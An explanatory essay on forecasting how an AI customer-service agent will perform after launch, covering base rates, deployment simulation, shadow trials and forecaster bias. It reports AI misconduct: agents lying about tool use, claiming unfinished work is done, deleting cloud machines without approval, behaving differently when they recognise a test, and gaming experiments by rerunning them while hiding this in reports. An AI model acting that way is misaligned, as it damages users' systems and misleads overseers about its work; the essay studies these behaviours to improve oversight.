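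An earlier Gartner forecast of this kind predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a proof of concept by the end of 2025, according to MSOE, an American engineering school. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, an undated page, later put the share at 50% or more "by the end of last year". If that means 2025, the forecast was technically correct but too low to be a good estimate. In 2018, Gartner also predicted that 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. According to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, articles claiming that 85% of AI projects fail to deliver may be misstating this forecast.

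People often attribute an 80% failure rate for AI projects to RAND, an American research institute. ITPro reports that RAND was citing other research, and that for its own study it interviewed 65 experts about why projects fail. The two accounts also word the figure differently, since ITPro's "as many as 80%" makes it a maximum and MSOE's "over 80%" makes it a minimum. Both say that AI projects fail twice as often as other technology projects. That comparison would be useful if failure were defined the same way for both kinds of project, but neither account defines it.

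A project failure rate can depend heavily on the definition of failure. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) cites a 1994 report by the Standish Group, a research firm, that 16% of software projects had succeeded and 31% had failed outright. The other 53% had cost too much, taken too long or delivered less than planned. The failure rate is therefore 31% or 84%, depending on whether those 53% count as failures. The paper also cites an estimate that organisations abandon 5% to 15% of software projects before or shortly after delivery, and it warns that software's reputation for failure may be exaggerated.

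### Cancelled projects and failed tasks

No formula converts the share of cancelled projects into a share of failed tasks. A company might cancel an agent that handles 95% of requests correctly because it costs more to run than it saves, or keep one that fails on 30% of requests because its staff catch the errors. If the refund team treated Gartner's 40% as a failure rate, it would forecast 60% success. If it used the 95% figure instead, it would forecast 5%. Both forecasts are far below the agent's recent test result of 188 passes in 200 cases, or 94%.

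Cancellation rates help predict whether the agent will still be in service in two years, and they help correct other firms' records for missing cases. Suppose firms launch 100 refund agents and later cancel 40 of them. The cancelled agents had succeeded on 65% of requests, and the remaining 60 succeed on 83%. The average for all 100 is 76%, but a team that looks only at agents still in service will find 83% and set its baseline seven points too high, even if every figure it collects is accurate.

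One survey does link failed AI projects to optimism. Among the IT operations managers surveyed by Gartner (2026), failure was most common when they expected AI to do more than it reliably could in complex and unpredictable systems. Of the managers who had setbacks, 38% blamed lasting skill gaps, and 38% said poor or limited data had directly caused a failure. These results are consistent with people expecting too much of agents, but the managers were explaining failures they already knew about. A manager whose project has just failed is likely to conclude that expectations were too high, whatever anyone expected at the start.

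### Calling something the outside view

Figures like these sound more authoritative when someone calls them the outside view. In the forum post *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) argued that the term now did more harm than good because people used it for much more than reference-class forecasting, including analogies, extrapolated trends, deference to experts and a general suspicion of strange conclusions. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had summarised the research on expert forecasting and urged people to use the outside view much more. The 2021 post recommended dropping the term and naming the method actually used.

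Kokotajlo's post opens with someone's claim that an AGI takeoff, a rapid rise of AI to very high ability, can only be understood using the outside view because no one has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view works best when there are many past cases to learn from. The success of reference-class forecasting is not evidence that loose analogies work, even though both are called the "outside view".

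One reader praised the post but disagreed with its main recommendation, which they found too absolute. They thought many of the uses Kokotajlo criticised were legitimate, and they often made better predictions by remembering to take an outside view. They argued that people misusing a term isn't a good enough reason to stop using it.

The refund team could keep the term "outside view" and still follow most of Kokotajlo's advice. If an engineer says that the outside view is 80%, a colleague can ask which agents the figure covers and what happened to them. The trade group's average would pass that test. A comparison with the Space Shuttle is an analogy, which the team might use to identify a danger to look for but can't use to estimate a failure rate for refunds. Anyone who argues that the agent will do better than any past one because AI is improving quickly is extrapolating a trend, and the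 team would have to defend the argument as an extrapolation.

### Are old rates already out of date?

Rapid improvement is the most serious objection to using past agents at all. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, and the leading AI models scored under 1%, as the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Anyone who had used the March results as a base rate for these two models would have been wrong by at least 69 points.

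Professional forecasters have made the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. However, according to a comment under the post, this meant solving 5 of only 15 problems, and earlier models had together already solved three. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so the jump in score looks larger than the actual improvement.

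The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar pattern in older forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates predictions that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Both subject experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

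These forecasters were too pessimistic about future test scores, which the refund team doesn't have to predict. Its agent has already scored 94%, and that score includes any benefit from a better model. The team doesn't know the gap between that score and the agent's success rate with real customers. It can therefore set aside the low scores of older agents and still learn from how far their success rates fell after testing. This works only if the gap changes more slowly than the scores do.

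Cases involving older models may still be a useful comparison for an agent built on a better one. In customer service, for example, customers will still leave out order numbers and companies will still change their refund policies, although a better model may cope better when they do. People also give better models harder work, which can hold down the success rate in use. In Princeton's reliability study, the newest models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable.

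There is little direct evidence. METR's comparison of automated tests with maintainers' decisions couldn't establish whether the gap between them was changing. For the leading models, the trend could plausibly range from narrowing by 20 points a year to widening by 28. At the fastest narrowing, a 24-point gap would almost disappear within 15 months. METR's experiments on programmers' speed are another reason not to rely on old errors, because the tools may have improved enough within a year to make the old correction wrong.

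In an MIT study described by Fortune (2026) and unconnected with the NANDA report, researchers tested 41 language models on more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks from various occupations and found gradual improvement. The study didn't compare test scores with results in deployment, so it can't show whether the gap between them is stable, though its findings might seem to show slower progress in real work.

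The forecast also depends on how a team measures the gap between test and real-world performance. Suppose an older agent passed 80% of its test cases and succeeded on 65% of real requests, and the new one passes 94% of its test cases. If the gap in percentage points stays the same, the new agent will succeed on 94 − 15 = 79% of real requests. But the older agent also failed 1.75 times as often on real requests as in the test. If that ratio stays the same instead, the new agent will fail on 6% × 1.75 = 10.5% of real requests and succeed on 89.5%. The two forecasts differ by more than ten points, although both assume the gap hasn't changed. A team with records of several earlier agents can check whether the difference in points or the ratio of failure rates has been steadier.

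### Giving recent cases more weight

A team doesn't have to choose between trusting old cases fully and throwing them away. It can give each case a weight that halves after a fixed period, h:

weight = 0.5^(age/h)

With a half-life of six months, a launch from six months ago gets a weight of one half and a launch from two years ago gets one sixteenth. Suppose a company's past agents had test-to-field gaps of 15 points two years ago, 13 points 18 months ago, 8 points a year ago and 10 points six months ago. The estimated gap for a new agent is the weighted average of these four gaps.

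The last column of the table shows how many equally weighted cases would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one. This number is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Half-life | Estimated gap | Equivalent number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 11.5 points | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 10.7 points | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 10.2 points | 2.6 |
| 3 months | 9.8 points | 1.7 |

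A shorter half-life makes the evidence more current but leaves less of it. This is the same trade-off as between similar cases and numerous ones, since age is another way a past agent can differ from the new one. In this example, the choice of half-life changes the estimate by less than two points, so the company has little to gain from a very short one.

A company with a longer record can choose the half-life by testing several values. For each value, it estimates the gap for each past launch using only the launches that came before, then compares the estimate with the actual gap. It then uses the half-life that gave the smallest errors. Four launches are too few for this, because one unusual agent would decide the result.

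A weighted average also lags behind a steady trend. With a six-month half-life, the average age of the evidence in the example is just over ten months. If gaps are shrinking by four points a year, the estimate will be about 3.5 points too large. The company could correct for this by extending the trend, but with only four agents it would be guessing at the trend too. When it changes to a much better model, it might do better to keep the weighted estimate and widen the range around it, then replace the old cases with the new agent's own results as they come in.

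## Can deployment be rehearsed before launch?

A company can collect some of a new agent's own results before many customers depend on it, by replaying old conversations through it, running it alongside staff on incoming requests, or releasing it to a few customers. OpenAI has tested the replay method by recording the rates it predicted and comparing them with what happened after launch.

### Replaying old conversations

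Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method they developed at OpenAI, which they call deployment simulation. It estimates how often a new model will misbehave:

1. The team picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
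2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model grades each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of its rate after launch. The team then freezes its forecasts and the grading instructions.
5. After launch, the team grades a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compares the rates.

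The refund team could do this with chats its staff have handled. The team would get the right mix of easy and hard requests without estimating it, as long as customers kept asking for the same things. But it would measure failures per reply, not per request. If the agent gets 97% of replies right and a refund takes four replies, only about 89% of refunds will be free of mistakes, assuming errors are independent. OpenAI's rates are also per reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies in a row didn't noticeably improve its forecasts.

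### The results for GPT-5

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the study is mainly about how a chatbot misbehaves rather than how often an agent fails at its task.

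The simulation was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Among faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 84% of the time. On nine kinds of harmful content, it was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the usual test in seven.

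Predicted and actual fault rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a rate counts the same whether the fault is rare or common. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies the previous model's rates.

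OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. If a fault really occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Some forecasts were much worse:

| Fault | Previous model's rate | Simulated rate for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
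| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Rates are per 100,000 replies.*

Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do sums while pretending to have searched the web. It was 21 times as common as the simulation had indicated. Williams and colleagues also ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the first model to behave this way, and found that the audit would have revealed the problem before launch. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common.

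### Copying the previous model's rates

A forecast that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did is an outside view. It uses no information about the new model, only the outcome of the most similar past case, so it amounts to reference-class forecasting with a single case.

Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that their simulation would beat this simple forecast, but the results didn't support it. They scored each method by the probability its forecasts gave to the faults they later counted. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

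The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 faults whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rates had changed less. This division favours the simulation in the first group because it selects faults for which a forecast of no change was far off, and nobody knows before launch which faults those will be. Still, the simulation did detect that lying about tools would triple, which no record of the previous model could have shown.

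The headline comparison uses forecasts that OpenAI registered in April 2026, after it released GPT-5.4. OpenAI had registered a first set on 6 March, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before launch, weren't clearly more accurate than estimates based on the previous model's rates or on the difficult prompts.

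The researchers also corrected two mistakes. One had put the previous model's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the simulation look better by comparison. After both corrections, the simulation still beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

### Did the errors lean towards optimism?

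For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate was too low for 12 faults, too high for seven and correct for one. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. The forecasts were also optimistic on average. Averaged as ratios, they were 32% below the actual rates, or 22% below without calculator hacking. Forecasts for harmful content over three releases were too low in 18 of 27 cases and too high in eight. These cases aren't independent, though, since the forecast for harassment was too low every time.

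To find out why the forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Apart from chance, any difference from its actual rates then had to come from the simulated environment. Comparing this run with the original forecast showed how much error came from using an older model's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect a mismatch, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software of the live service. Wishful thinking is an unlikely cause, because the forecasts came directly from counts of graded replies.

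Using more recent conversations might also help, because the rate of a fault often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may have caused some of that variation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the same check for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults. These figures cover only errors that come from the simulated environment, so a forecast for a new model could be further off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, included such forecasts for GPT-5.5 and warned that they were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed its measuring method too much to score them fairly. A team that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep using the same measuring method until the results are in.

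### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and services that keep changing. OpenAI can't recreate all of them, and an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the rehearsal is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. It could read the original conversation, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool responses and read from network services without changing them. They tested how realistic the simulations were on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given its coding agent. A third model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time when the simulator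 had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In July, this kind of rehearsal correctly predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

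### Models that recognise a test

A rehearsal will be misleading if the model can tell it is a rehearsal and behaves better as a result. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to separate runs of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model correctly labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests. Many of these tests were recognizable from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The model mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, mostly ones in which people were trying out the model or doing schoolwork. It labeled only 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, so it couldn't distinguish them from real ones.

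A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works. In two groups of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% of runs in one group and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Simulated tools seem to make a rehearsal easier to recognise, at least for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a rehearsal of 54,218 coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work on those tasks, which several models had done. A judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

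Astra had 34 serious faults in this rehearsal, 53% fewer than its predecessor's 73. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had shown signs of recognising a test, the reduction was 57%. Recognising tests therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, unless Astra sometimes did so without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Rehearsals with public data

Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its conversations. Williams and colleagues instead tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that people contributed to in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Still, 64% of the time the WildChat rehearsal correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

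The public data predicted agent-related faults much less well than other faults. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked separately at six such faults, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was done. The raw average error for these six was about 37 times as large as for the others, though a few extreme errors may account for much of that. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they give little idea of long tasks. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

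The refund team would do better to use its own transcripts, even if it had only a few thousand of them.

### Shadow trials

A shadow trial tests an agent on requests as they arrive. Suppose the retailer's staff continue to serve customers for two weeks while the agent receives a copy of each request and proposes a response. Ordinary software blocks any payments or messages the agent tries to send. Reviewers later grade the agent's proposals and the staff's decisions without knowing which are which. Grading the staff's decisions too shows how strict the reviewers are, as grading human-written code did in METR's study of maintainers.

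The agent has to deal with current policies, live order data and customers' own wording. This avoids the two problems with OpenAI's simulation, old conversations and an artificial environment, but only up to the agent's first action. If the agent would have asked for an order number and the employee asks for a photograph instead, the customer sends a photograph. If the agent proposes a refund and the software blocks it, the database still shows no refund when the agent next checks. The team can grade the agent's first decision but has to simulate the rest of the conversation.

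A shadow trial also can't show how customers will react to the agent, because employees still make the decisions. After launch, some customers might find that the agent accepts weak excuses and start claiming refunds they aren't owed. The trial is safe only if the software blocks every tool that can change something, including ones the team doesn't expect the agent to use.

### Gradual release

In a gradual release, the agent's actions take effect, but only for some users. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early partners before releasing it. OpenAI first used GPT-6 Astra internally, with restrictions. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement described a subsequent release to a limited set of organisations, followed by paying ChatGPT users over the next few days.

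Even a small release can reveal a badly wrong forecast. Suppose the refund team expects 94% success and decides to pause if 11 or more of the first 100 requests go wrong. The team has only a 4% chance of pausing unnecessarily if the forecast is right, and a 90% chance of pausing if the true success rate is 85%. It has to choose the threshold in advance, or it may be tempted to excuse each failure as it happens.

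Like a small test, a small release will usually miss rare failures, such as a wrong payment once in 500 requests. Some failures also take weeks to discover, such as a wrong payment that a customer disputes after seeing it on a bank statement. If the company doubles the number of users every day, the agent could be serving everyone before the first such complaint arrives.

The first users may also differ from later ones. Employees and volunteers probably know more about the agent's limits and put up with more mistakes than the average customer. The retailer can avoid this by choosing customers at random, but it will still learn only about the version it releases.

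### Failures too rare to appear in a rehearsal

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A rehearsal with a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. If none appears, a team can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use tests before launch to estimate the risk of rare failures afterwards. A request that a model handles safely in one test might still cause a failure once in a thousand runs, so they measure this chance for every test request, either by running it many times or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer. They then use the ten riskiest requests to work out how the highest risk grows with the number of requests, and extend that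 trend to the number expected after launch.

If p is the risk of the riskiest request, the method assumes that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 refund requests has a 0.1% chance of causing a wrong payment, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6.

| Number of requests | −ln p | Risk of the riskiest request |
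|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% (forecast) |

A team that ran the first 1,000 requests once each would probably see no wrong payments, but if the trend held, it should expect several in 100,000. A small trial with real users can therefore have no failures even when a full launch would produce some.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, so it was more often too high than too low, unlike OpenAI's simulation. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ones, was too low in 72% of cases. The researchers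 also forecast the highest probability that a model would choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

The researchers never extended a trend by more than a factor of a thousand, and they assumed that the kinds of request stayed the same. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and customers bring new problems. Measuring small risks can also be expensive, since running each of the refund team's 200 cases 500 times would take 100,000 runs. Those runs could show which cases occasionally come close to a wrong payment. But if none of the 200 cases can trigger a particular fault, every measured risk for that fault will be zero, leaving no trend to extend.

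## Do observers, critics or the agents themselves forecast better?

Someone still has to turn the evidence from a rehearsal into a forecast. If developers tend to be too optimistic, their company could get forecasts from the agent itself, people outside the team or colleagues whose job is to find faults. It could also train its forecasters or track their accuracy.

Some of these methods mainly lower every forecast. Like an uplift, this can correct the average but can't separate good agents from bad ones. Other methods help identify which tasks or agents are likely to fail.

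### Agents' forecasts of their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues had three AI models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A separate run of the same model estimated the chance that the work would pass the benchmark's tests. It did this under three conditions: before any work began, using the task and the existing code; after seeing the finished change; and after being required to look for bugs in that change.

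| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of this benchmark's tasks are broken, so the tests probably rejected some correct work. That can't explain the whole gap, because even if the tests had rejected a correct solution from every model on every broken task, the models' success rates would have been about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the estimates they gave after the work.

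Using the same forecast for every task would have been more accurate than using the models' own estimates. A forecast of 35% for every GPT task has a Brier score of 0.23, while GPT's own estimates scored 0.40 after the work and 0.31 after the search for bugs. A fixed forecast also beats the other two models' estimates. A company could set such a forecast without asking the agent, but it would need results from earlier tasks.

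Looking for bugs helped because the ordinary reviewers mostly noted a change's strengths and rarely tried to prove it wrong. In one task, the agent had to make a library catalogue return a new identifier, and its one-line addition failed. An ordinary reviewer had found the addition plausible and given it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25% after noticing that a later step would still leave the identifier out.

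The search, though, lowered the GPT reviewer's estimates by about the same amount for work that passed (11 points) as for work that failed (12 points). Gemini's estimates fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These two may have become better at recognising bad work, but the differences could be due to chance.

If a search for bugs lowers every estimate equally, a statistical correction can do the same job with less effort. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts GPT's stated confidence into a probability of success. This reduced the typical gap between confidence and results to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the search. But the paper describes no separate set of tasks for testing the curve. If the researchers fitted and scored it on the same 100 tasks, such a small gap was almost guaranteed. GPT's confidence was so weakly related to which tasks succeeded that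 the curve would mostly replace it with the average success rate. The error would probably be larger on new tasks, because a 35% success rate measured on 100 tasks is uncertain by about nine points in either direction.

Asking several models isn't a reliable check either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether a change would pass, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

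### Do agents learn from failure?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models become less confident after failing. They offered each model nine coding jobs in a row. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could decline any job. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half, and told it the result of every job it attempted. They repeated this with 512 different sequences.

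The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less confident and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Every model remained somewhat overconfident. The models that earned more became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do, and most of their gains came from declining more jobs. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs, although its stated confidence had fallen much less than its acceptance rate.

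In longer coding tasks, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average estimate fell to 17% three quarters of the way through, below its actual success rate of 27%. But its confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to complete than on those it failed, so the drop didn't help identify which runs to stop. All these models are at least a year old, and Princeton's reliability study found that newer agents are better calibrated. A team would have to check its own agent's calibration before relying on the agent's estimates.

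An agent's account of finished work can also be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training technique. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method, and Claude Fable 5's brought no real improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until luck produced a better score, deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

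These models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so their reports don't show what they believed. Reading an agent's logs might fix this, but recalibrating its confidence wouldn't. An agent can also misjudge the standard it has to meet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions and did all the engineering unaided. The researchers who originally studied those questions rejected both resulting papers, partly because the agents had a poor sense of what was good enough to publish.

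### Outsiders who believe the plan

The standard advice for correcting optimism is to ask an outsider, but outsiders can be optimistic too. Chen and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people predicted others' exam scores and generosity more accurately than those others did themselves. Observers in the 1994 tutorial experiment were, if anything, too cautious. On Manifold, however, the crowd overestimated people's chances of achieving personal goals by 4.4 points, and the optimism came largely from outsiders.

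Questions about outside events, such as elections, had almost no such bias (0.9 points). The difference appeared within a day of trading. Most questions opened at 50%, and on the first day other users lowered the price of outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards their actual rate. They lowered the price of people's goals by only 0.8 points, although people achieved fewer than half of those goals. Prices were also too high when the person who had set the goal never traded.

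Outsiders who had dealt with the person before did no better than strangers. Bettors seem to have taken some account of past results, since prices were higher for people who had more often achieved their earlier goals, but they were too optimistic about people with good and bad records alike. The person's own trades supplied 38% of the movement towards the right answer, and nearly half of that came on the last day. For people who asked about outside events, the figure was 9%.

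Chen and colleagues can't tell whether bettors wanted people to succeed or just had little information besides the stated goal. A manager from another department may likewise want a launch to go well, and may know only what the launch proposal says. In METR's 2025 trial, outside experts were even more optimistic about AI tools than the programmers who used them.

Being independent of the team is therefore not enough to make an outsider forecast well. It would be better to show the outsider how comparable agents performed and ask for a forecast before they see the team's. The developers should then explain what they know about this agent that the outsider doesn't. The Manifold study didn't test this procedure. It also used play money and goals that, unlike an agent's success rate, depend on a person's effort.

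A statistical correction based on earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, which could be due to chance. The prices' main weakness was that they separated successes from failures less well than prices for outside events did. A formula that only adjusts the price can't supply the missing information.

### Imagining that the launch has failed

Some team members may already have doubts but keep quiet. McDermott (2023) describes a class in which the psychologist Gary Klein showed the agenda and asked for questions or comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events, but nobody spoke.

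Klein's remedy is the premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. The online guide *The premortem* gives his steps:

1. The leader explains the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, people take turns reading out one reason until the group has recorded them all.
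5. The manager uses the list to improve the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a military team was developing software for planning air campaigns. A member who had been silent until the premortem pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

Articles about premortems often cite a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. The researchers didn't assess whether those reasons were any good, so the experiment doesn't support Klein's claim that this made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons.

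Later experiments give better support. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that expert judges rated both creative and plausible. They were also more likely to find the serious problems that had arisen unexpectedly in the real project on which the exercise was based.

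Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a flu lockdown. Doing a premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. But confidence also recovered the most in the premortem group once they had thought of solutions. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and a premortem could make a team that had already allowed for real conditions too pessimistic.

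Finding a risk is useful only if somebody acts on it, and a team may find problems without changing its plans. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, and thought the technique was good at bringing out risks. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams at the start of a year-long project. The teams listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies on average. Many of the reasons concerned overcomplicated games, yet few teams simplified their designs.

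The refund team could imagine that the company has switched off its agent after three months because of wrong payments. An engineer might then remember that the test database has no orders paid for with two cards. The team can add such orders to the test and measure how often the agent gets them wrong, which is more useful than lowering the forecast by an arbitrary amount.

### Listing failures separately

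A team could instead estimate the chance of each kind of failure and combine the estimates. This approach is called unpacking, and it relies on the finding that people judge a possibility as more likely when someone describes it explicitly. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* reports that Kruger and Evans found in 2004 that people gave longer and more realistic time estimates after breaking a task into steps.

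Other results are less consistent. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance, and Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, found no benefit in an online experiment. The total can also depend on how finely the team divides the list. An engineer who gives "wrong order" a 3% chance might give 2% each to a mistyped number, a duplicate order and a closed account, which doubles the total to 6% without any new evidence.

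Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* reports four experiments with software professionals, in which more work on identifying risks sometimes led to more optimistic estimates and greater confidence in them. Perhaps a long list of risks makes people feel that a project is under control. A team that wants both a list of risks and a forecast might do better to use the list to choose tests and base the forecast on the test results.

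### An hour of training

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested whether people can learn to forecast better. Over four years, volunteers in a tournament run for American intelligence agencies predicted world events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Some volunteers, chosen at random, received less than an hour of training, which taught them to start from a reference class, average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases.

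Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters every year. In the fourth year, the averages were 0.35 with training and 0.38 without, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Training reduced overconfidence and made people better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

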